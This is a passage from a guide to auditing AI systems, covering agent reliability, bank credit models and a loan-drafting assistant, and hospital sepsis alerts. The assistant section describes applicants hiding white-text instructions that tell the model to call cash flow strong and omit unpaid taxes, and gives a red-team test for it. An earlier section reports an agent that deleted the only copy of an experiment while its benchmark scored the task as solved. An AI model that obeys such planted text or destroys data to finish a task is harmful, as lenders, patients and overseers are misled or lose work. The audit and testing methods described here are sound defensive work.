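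Kaur compared about 9,000 real chatbot queries with the prompts in two public safety tests. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Their writers meant them to resemble attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison, so the difference doesn't make them bad tests. But an auditor can't use a clean result on them to put an upper limit on the rate of harm in ordinary use.

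Benchmark scores can also be too high because the questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its data from developers to reduce this risk, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A hospital can do this more easily by testing the tool on its own unpublished letters, preferably ones written after the developer finished training the model. It should not give the vendor those letters in advance, because the vendor might adjust the tool's instructions until it handles them correctly.

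### Agents that work in many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, such as finding an invoice, checking it and paying it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which falls below one half at 69 steps.

Real agents don't follow this formula, because they sometimes recover from mistakes and their errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which people had identified the first mistake. Agents still completed the task after a first mistake 30.5% of the time. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Agents may also get worse during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs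 to 0.44 in the last third.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation between errors. A rising error rate is a likelier explanation, because correlation alone would make success fall more slowly if the average error rate stayed the same. In 100-step runs with 1% of steps wrong, for example, 37% of runs would have no errors if errors were independent, and about 90% would have none if errors always came ten at a time.

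An auditor therefore can't calculate a task's success rate from the success rates of its steps, and should test whole tasks. The bound then applies per task, so even after 300 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. The test tasks also need to be as long as the real ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks cover episodes lasting minutes, and lists reliability over hours or days as an open problem.

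An agent can complete a task and still do damage along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment, but the benchmark scored the task as solved. AI graders often miss such mistakes. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. The auditor should check every payment, deletion and change to a record in the log, as well as the final result.

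The logs often contain warnings that the agents ignored. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Multi-step tasks also complicate tests of whether an agent could do something dangerous, such as break into a payment system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four stages, where testers start the agent ten times at each stage and it always fails. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures still allow a success rate of about 9% at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 stage attempts in total. If the agent keeps its progress,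 its chance stays below 1% for only ten. The auditor therefore needs to know whether a failure erases progress, for example whether a stolen password still works after the next stage of the attack fails.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some critical systems need failure rates too low for any feasible test to demonstrate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

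Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. If the software handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. The summarising model can also produce test summaries much faster than the hospital needs them, but someone must check each one. Showing that fewer than one summary in a million has a serious error takes about 3 million test summaries without one. At five minutes each, checking them would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of work for one clinician.

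Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. If software has run for t hours without failing and an observer knows nothing else about it, the observer should expect an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, after 1,000 clean summaries there is an even chance that the next 1,000, which the hospital produces in two days, will also be clean.

The hospital usually has other evidence, which might come from similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini show that such evidence adds less than people expect. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate also assumes that the new product is much like the old ones, which is hard to establish for a retrained model.

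The limit was not meant to be fixed for all software. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective, says that it depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. The paper also notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt is now about the method used to judge the answers.

Another response is to design the system so that less depends on testing. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if a system has few interacting parts and simple interactions. The hospital could have ordinary software copy allergies and doses directly from the record, and let the model write only the rest of the summary. The auditor can check a short copying program far more thoroughly than a language model.

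The hospital can also add an independent safeguard, such as a pharmacist who checks each summary. If the model makes a serious error in 0.3% of summaries and the pharmacist misses 10% of those errors, 0.03% of summaries, or 60 a year, still contain a serious error after the check. The auditor should measure the pharmacist's miss rate on the model's own errors, which may be the hardest to notice. If the pharmacist misses half of them, the number rises to 300 a year.

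Engineers met the same problem when they had separate teams write several versions of one program. The versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the combination was less reliable than it would have been if they had failed independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that the approach brings some improvement but no agreement on how much.

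## Auditing a model in a bank

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets wants to buy two AI products. One is a credit model that estimates how likely each applicant for a personal loan is to default, or stop repaying, within a year. The other is an assistant built on a large language model that reads the accounts, tax returns and bank statements small businesses submit, then drafts the credit file a loan officer uses to decide whether to lend. The auditor can compare the credit model's predictions with what borrowers later did. The assistant writes prose and can act in the bank's systems, so the auditor also has to examine its permissions and the people who check its work.

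### What SR 26-2 asks of a bank

The main American guidance on validating credit models is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replacing guidance from 2011. The agencies divide validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

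The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. An auditor can use the bank's records to check their standing. If validators raised 30 objections last year and business managers overrode all 30, the bank does not have effective challenge.

Internal auditors should ask whether the validators chose suitable loans for the test and whether anyone acted on the results. A bank could hire an outside auditor to validate the model or to check the validation, so the contract should specify which.

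A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see the code, the training data or the method. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the SR 26-2 letter, adds that a bank should justify and evaluate any changes that adapt a vendor's model to its needs.

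An auditor can learn a lot about a vendor's credit model without seeing its code. The vendor should at least disclose the model's inputs, which borrowers and years the training data covers, and how many days late a payment must be to count as a default. The auditor can then change one input at a time. If an applicant's missed payments rise from zero to three and the predicted risk falls, something is wrong. The auditor can also build a simple model from the bank's own loans. If it ranks borrowers almost as well as the vendor's model, the bank gains little from the vendor's hidden complexity.

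SR 26-2 is not binding, and supervisors cannot criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers the credit model but not the assistant, because it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (software that can act by itself).

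### Back-testing the credit model

To back-test the model, the auditor takes 10,000 personal loans the bank made two years ago and compares the model's predictions with the repayment records. The model should get only the information the bank had on the day of each application, because a credit report downloaded today might already show the default the model is supposed to predict.

The table gives invented results.

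| Predicted default rate | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 38 | 0.95% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 97 | 3.2% |
| 8% | 2,000 | 160 | 214 | 10.7% |
| 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 231 | 23.1% |

The model ranks the four groups correctly, but it is poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted default rates don't match the actual ones. If the prediction for the 8% group were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would usually be between 136 and 184, but it was 214. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, it would have set its interest rates to cover losses of $960,000 in this group but actually lost $1,284,000.

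Vendors often advertise AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged. A high AUC therefore does not show that the bank can use the predictions to set prices. The vendor can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the predictions, for example by turning 8% into 10.7%. The auditor should then test the adjusted model on loans that were not used to make the adjustment.

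Borrowers do not default independently, because a recession or the closure of a large employer affects many of them at once. The back-test should therefore include loans from a bad year, if the bank has the records.

A back-test also leaves out everyone the bank refused. If the old system rejected all applicants with less than a year in their job, the bank has no repayment records to test the new model's predictions for them. The vendor may have results from lenders with looser rules. Otherwise the bank can approve a small random sample of people just below its usual standard to see whether they repay, and accept the extra losses.

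### Checking the reasons given to refused applicants

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. A lender that tells an applicant only that their score was too low does not meet this requirement.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and the model gives one applicant 14%. The vendor's software lists "high credit card balances" as the main reason. When the auditor lowers the balances to a level typical of approved applicants and runs the model again, the risk falls only to 13.6%. When the auditor restores the balances and instead changes the applicant's time in their current job from four months to three years, the risk falls to 9.5%. The refusal letter, which cited the balances, therefore gave the wrong reason, and an applicant who believed it might pay off the cards, apply again and be refused again.

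The auditor can repeat this check for 200 refusals, but has to change related inputs together. Lower card balances also mean that an applicant is using a smaller share of their credit limit, so changing only one of the two creates an applicant who could not exist. Two reasonable methods of comparison can produce different reasons for a refusal, because a four-month job may look normal beside all applicants but unusual beside approved ones. The bank should choose a method before launch and keep to it. The auditor should also read the finished letters, because the software that turns the model's reason codes into sentences may use the wrong sentence.

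### Comparing approval rates

The auditor then runs the model on last year's applications from two groups of 1,000 people. It would approve 640 people in Group A, or 64%, and 480 in Group B, or 48%:

0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75

Employers publish this same impact ratio under New York's hiring law, but American lending law has no equivalent of the 0.8 warning threshold.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap. If the model's true approval rate were the same for both groups, the standard error of the difference would be

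√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The actual gap of 16 points is about seven times as large. With only 25 people in each group, the standard error would be 14 points and the same gap could easily be chance.

The ratio can also hide a gap when most people get a loan. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.98, but the second group's refusal rate is twice as high. The report should therefore give both approval rates as well as the ratio.

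The ratio does not show why the rates differ. For example, the model might approve 80% of applicants with good payment records and 40% of the others, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group A | Group B | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with good payment records | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Other applicants | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Overall approval rate | 64% | 48% | |

Here the difference in payment records explains the whole gap, but the model may still be unfair. The auditor can check calibration separately for each group. If borrowers in Group B with a predicted risk of 8% default only 5% of the time, the model overstates their risk. An input may also lower one group's approvals while barely improving the predictions, as time at the current address might for renters.

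American lenders generally may not ask about race on applications for credit other than mortgages, so auditors often estimate applicants' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods. This misclassifies some people, so the measured gap between racial groups may be larger or smaller than the real one.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

The auditor can look for another model that predicts defaults about as well with a smaller gap. Someone with the training data can produce dozens of versions by removing inputs, changing the model's settings or penalising the gap during training. The bank usually has to ask the vendor to do this. The versions should approve the same number of people overall, because a model that refuses more applicants will have fewer defaults.

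In this invented example, each version approves 1,120 of the 2,000 applicants.

| Version | Approval rates (A and B) | Ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 64% and 48% | 0.75 | 45 |
| Without time at address | 61% and 51% | 0.84 | 46 |
| Trained with a heavy penalty on the gap | 59% and 53% | 0.90 | 71 |

The bank would struggle to justify keeping the current model over the second version, since one extra default could easily be due to chance. The third version is a harder choice because it would cost the bank about $156,000 more than the current model, at $6,000 per default. Some of these defaults are estimates for people the bank has never lent to, so the comparison is less precise than it looks in the table.

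Upstart, an American company whose model assesses borrowers for partner banks, let an outside monitor do this kind of search. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, a higher price for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to an independent review by the law firm Relman Colfax, which published four reports from 2021 to 2024.

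The monitor estimated applicants' race and found that the model approved Black applicants at a much lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for less discriminatory versions of the model. By the final report, the monitor and Upstart had reached an impasse over how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up. A bank can avoid some of this argument by deciding, before the search, how many extra defaults it would accept for a given reduction in the approval gap.

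### The current American rules on disparate impact

Disparate treatment, which remains illegal, occurs when a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule, such as a minimum time at the current address, disadvantages one group and either lacks sufficient justification or could be replaced by a less discriminatory rule that serves the same purpose. The search for a less discriminatory model comes from the concept of disparate impact.

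In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact. The amended rule took effect on 21 July and still applies, but two lawsuits could overturn it. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and both sides will keep filing arguments until 12 January 2027. Two civil rights and community development groups brought the second case on 29 October. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) names the Legal Defense Fund, which took part in the Upstart agreement, as one of their representatives.

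If a court rejects the rule, banks may still have a defence for what they did while it applied, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if it is later found invalid. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* (2026) argues that this should limit any revived liability to future conduct, but acknowledges that it is uncertain what "good faith" means here.

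Disparate-impact testing still has a legal use. *The Future Of Fair Lending Under The CFPB's Regulation B Rule*, by a Holland & Knight lawyer, warns that lenders still face legal risk under the Fair Housing Act and state lending laws, and advises them to keep auditing. For the bank's personal loans, state law matters most, because the Fair Housing Act mainly concerns housing. The auditor should record which laws the test addresses, since a ratio of 0.75 may have different consequences for a mortgage than for a car loan.

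### What governs the assistant

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 and told banks to rely on their existing risk management instead. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that this left bankers to work out many of the answers themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners. It calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order from September. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC judges risk mainly by a system's consequences and autonomy. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than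 an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

State regulators have their own framework. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Consumer protection law also applies whether a person or a program makes the mistake. Existing guidance on outside suppliers covers the vendor, but US agencies proposed a replacement in September. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) explains that banks had often applied the existing guidance too uniformly. The agencies have since extended the comment period on the proposal.

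In April, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) promised a request for information on model risk and AI "in the near future". The request would collect views before any new guidance. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include no such request up to 13 November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published about its IT examinations.

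In Britain, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. SS1/23 treats systems with qualitative output as models, so it can cover a drafting assistant, whereas SR 26-2 covers only systems that produce quantitative estimates. The authority also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, so the auditor knows who is accountable for an unresolved finding.

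The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) also published a supervisory toolkit in 2026. IOSCO's work does not bind banks directly. Because its members regulate securities markets, the toolkit is more relevant to a bank's trading or investment advice tools than to its lending tools.

### Testing the assistant's access and authority

The auditor starts with a written statement of what the assistant may do. The OCC suggests setting these boundaries "in terms that can be tested", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For this bank, the statement might allow the assistant to read the file of the business named in a request and save a draft there, but not to open other customers' files, send messages outside the bank or change a risk grade.

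To test data access, the auditor adds an invented customer with a distinctive detail, such as a bakery in a disused lighthouse, to a staging copy of the bank's system. The auditor then asks for drafts about other businesses, including some that invite a comparison with similar firms. If the lighthouse appears in a draft, the assistant has opened a file it should not have. The auditor also needs to search the access log, because the assistant might read the file without mentioning it.

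Limiting which files the assistant can open is not enough if it can infer private facts from the files it is allowed to read. A sole trader's bank statement might show monthly payments to a cancer clinic, and the assistant's draft should not speculate about the owner's health. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says supervisors were asking whether AI tools can infer data beyond their authorised limits.

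To test the assistant's authority, the auditor signs in with its account and tries each forbidden action without using the language model. The vendor may have instructed the model never to change a risk grade, but models sometimes fail to follow instructions. If the account has permission to change the grade, the control is too weak, even if the assistant never tried to do so during testing.

Someone at the bank should also switch the assistant off while it is working on a file, and the auditor should time how long it takes to stop. The auditor then picks 20 finished drafts and asks the bank to reconstruct how each was produced, including the documents the assistant read, the model version, the actions it took and the person who approved the draft. If the bank can't do this in a test, it is unlikely to manage it after a customer complains.

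### Instructions hidden in an applicant's documents

An applicant can try to manipulate the assistant by hiding instructions in a document. The applicant might write, in white letters on a white page, that the assistant should describe cash flow as strong and leave out unpaid taxes. A loan officer would not see the words, but the software that extracts text from the file would pass them to the model.

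The auditor prepares 150 files from businesses with unpaid taxes and adds a hidden instruction to a copy of each. If the assistant leaves out the taxes for three of the original files and 12 of the altered ones, the instruction probably caused most of the nine additional omissions. The auditor should run each file several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The auditor should also vary the wording and position of the instructions, and include some instructions to take an action, such as emailing the file to an outside address.

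Even if every attack in the audit fails, a more skilled attacker might succeed. The bank should therefore limit what a manipulated assistant could do. If the assistant can only save drafts, the worst result is a misleading draft, which a loan officer could still catch.

The same method can test whether the assistant treats applicants differently. The auditor changes only the owner's name and address in a set of files and asks for new drafts. People then rate how favourable each draft is without knowing which version they are reading.

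### Whether reviewers catch its mistakes

The bank plans to have a loan officer approve every draft. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the OCC does not count just clicking "approve" as real oversight. Reviewers need the skill, information and power to reject the assistant's work.

Reviewers also need enough time, which the auditor can check with arithmetic. If the bank expects 12,000 files a year, it will have 48 on each of 250 working days, or 16 for each of three reviewers. Checking a draft properly against the original documents takes 40 minutes, so each reviewer would need 10 hours and 40 minutes a day. The auditor can reject this plan without testing the reviewers' attention.

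Suppose the bank adds reviewers, and the auditor then mixes 60 drafts containing known errors into two weeks of ordinary work. The reviewers catch 39, or 65%. If the assistant makes a serious error in 4% of its 12,000 files a year, at that rate the reviewers would miss about 168 of the 480 files with errors.

Auditors may find a remedy in the system's records. Suppose reviewers opened the original documents for 30 of the 60 drafts and caught 27 of the 30 errors in those drafts, but caught only 12 of the 30 errors in the others. Requiring reviewers to open the documents would probably help, though perhaps by less than this difference, because they may have opened the documents when a draft already looked wrong.

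The bank should keep the test files and rerun them after every model update, new prompt or change by the vendor. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes in these ways.

### Many banks with the same supplier

Suppose ten banks each use a credit model that has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the models are different and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion. If all ten banks use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the chance is 5%. An auditor at any one bank would find the same 5% risk in both cases.

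A shared credit model that wrongly judges a group of borrowers to be safe could lead all ten banks to lend too much to them. If the vendor then corrected the model, the banks might all stop lending to those borrowers in the same week, and businesses that depended on renewing their loans could fail. Even if every model is accurate, an outage at a shared cloud supplier could stop ten different assistants at once.

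The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that banks depend on a few suppliers and that similar models could lead institutions to act alike. In a follow-up in October 2025, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the FSB found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked much of the data they needed.

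Supervisors have since become more worried. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, October 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, described regulators asking banks about their use of advanced models, and the Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

Banks may not know which suppliers they share. Ten banks could buy AI assistants from ten vendors that all rely on one developer's model, and none of the banks would have a contract with that developer. Only someone able to compare the banks' records would see the connection. The EU already requires banks to give supervisors a register of their technology contracts, and in November 2025 European authorities used these registers to designate critical suppliers, including large cloud companies.

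An auditor can make such comparisons easier by recording each product's vendor, developer, model version and hosting company. The auditor can also test whether the bank could continue without its supplier. For the assistant, that might mean switching it off for a day while loan officers prepare the files by hand. If the bank's backup is a second vendor, the auditor should check whether that vendor uses the same underlying model.

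## Auditing a model in a hospital

Suppose the hospital wants an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every 15 minutes, a model would score each patient from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and notify a nurse if the score passed a threshold. The hospital also wants to know whether to keep the model that summarises patients' notes. The auditor can compare the alert's scores with what later happened to the patients, and each summary with the original notes. Before testing either model, the auditor should find out what a regulator has already checked.

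### What FDA clearance establishes

In the United States, most medical software that needs review gets it through 510(k) clearance. The vendor has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which roughly means that it has the same use and is as safe and effective. New kinds of product with low or moderate risk can go through a separate route called De Novo, which the company Prenosis used in 2024 for a sepsis tool.

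Either decision applies to a stated use and to the version the vendor submitted, along with any changes the FDA agreed to in advance. The auditor should compare the FDA's public summary with the hospital's plans. If the vendor tested the alert on adults in emergency departments, the alert's clearance is weak evidence that it works for patients recovering from surgery. The FDA also doesn't check whether the hospital's blood pressure readings reach the model on time, or whether the nurse who gets the alert is free to act on it.

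Some clinical software isn't legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. The table applies these criteria as the FDA interpreted them in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software.

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Note summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Depends on its inputs; hourly oxygen readings count as a pattern | Passes if it reads only written notes and single results |
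| Displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses and test results | Depends on the same inputs | Passes |
| Supports a clinician's judgement without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Fails | Usually passes; the FDA lists patient summaries among its examples |
| Lets the clinician check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on whether the clinician can trace each statement to the notes |

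The FDA names sepsis alerts as an example of software that still counts as a medical device. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor for proof of clearance, even if many other hospitals use the product.

The January guidance also relaxed an earlier rule. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may qualify, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device.

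For software outside the FDA's oversight, the hospital's test may be the only independent one. The auditor can still use the FDA's guidance to decide what to request. The FDA recommends that vendors of exempt software describe the data behind it, the validation results, and any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable.

### Generative devices, and the rules in Europe

The FDA has not decided how to review devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no requirements, and took comments until 19 October. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the consultation would inform future guidance. That guidance could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled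 Medical Devices* (2026).

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the ideas in the FDA's discussion paper. The FDA would judge each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Vendors would then test the finished product, rather than the language model inside it, on up to ten skills, including recognising emergencies and resisting planted instructions. They would confirm the results on clinical cases, using anything from past records or shadow mode to a full prospective study.

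The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared and has campaigned for this change, argues that a study before launch covers only one version of a device and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. But those failures would reach patients before anyone caught them, and hospitals would probably have to supply much of the data. If the agency adopts the idea, testing by hospitals will matter more.

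In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a notified body's review before sale. Britain has its own device regulator, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England also splits the safety work between seller and buyer. The DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer to document its software's hazards, and DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the software to do the same for its own wards and staff.

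### What happened when outsiders tested the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells records software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Among the cases it caught, only 183 were patients whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

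The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores from after a clinician acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

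Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, so the auditor should check which one the hospital has.

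*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also performed worse, and less consistently, in outside studies than in Epic's own reports.

### Deciding what counts as sepsis, and when

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so the auditor has to choose a definition that a computer can apply to the records, and the choice affects the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on the same 198,494 encounters under three common definitions.

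| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could quote the AUC from the second row and the precision (the share of alerts that are correct) from the first, and both figures would be true. The hospital should choose its definition of sepsis before seeing any results. Clinicians should also check the computer's labels by reading a sample of charts, including some labelled as free of sepsis. Sepsis-3, for example, relies on orders for antibiotics and cultures, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

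An alert is useful only if it comes before staff have worked out the problem. Dutta and colleagues discarded every score that came after a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Discarding scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

The auditor also has to decide whether to evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 hospital stays. When they counted each stay once, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked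 every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Counting by stay ignores false alarms that came long before a patient developed sepsis. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis usually left within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The size of the difference varies. Dutta and colleagues, who had retrained the model on local records, measured a drop of only 0.05, from 0.89 to 0.84, when they judged each score against the next eight hours. The hospital needs the count by stay to know how many cases the alert could catch, and the hourly count to know what nurses would experience.

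Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. The auditor should test the alert with the muting rule the hospital plans to use.

### Past records first, then shadow mode

Running the model on last year's admissions is quick and harms nobody. As in the bank's back-test, the model should get only what staff could have known at the time. This is difficult because a records system may file a blood result under the time when a nurse took the sample. If that was 9:00 and the result arrived at 10:30, the test would give the model the result 90 minutes too early. If the vendor has retrained the model on the hospital's records, the test needs admissions from a different period.

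This test also helps the hospital choose a threshold. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The auditor should count patients whom the model could not score in time. Epic advises ignoring scores from the second version of its model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.70).

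Running the alert in shadow mode, with staff unable to see its scores, reveals faults that do not show up in old records, such as a data feed that stops at midnight. It also prevents the alert from affecting the outcome it is meant to predict. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied a live system and acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures, although sepsis rates did not change after the launch. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both used shadow mode.

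The length of the trial depends on the number of sepsis cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within four percentage points either way, the auditor needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.04² = 384 cases

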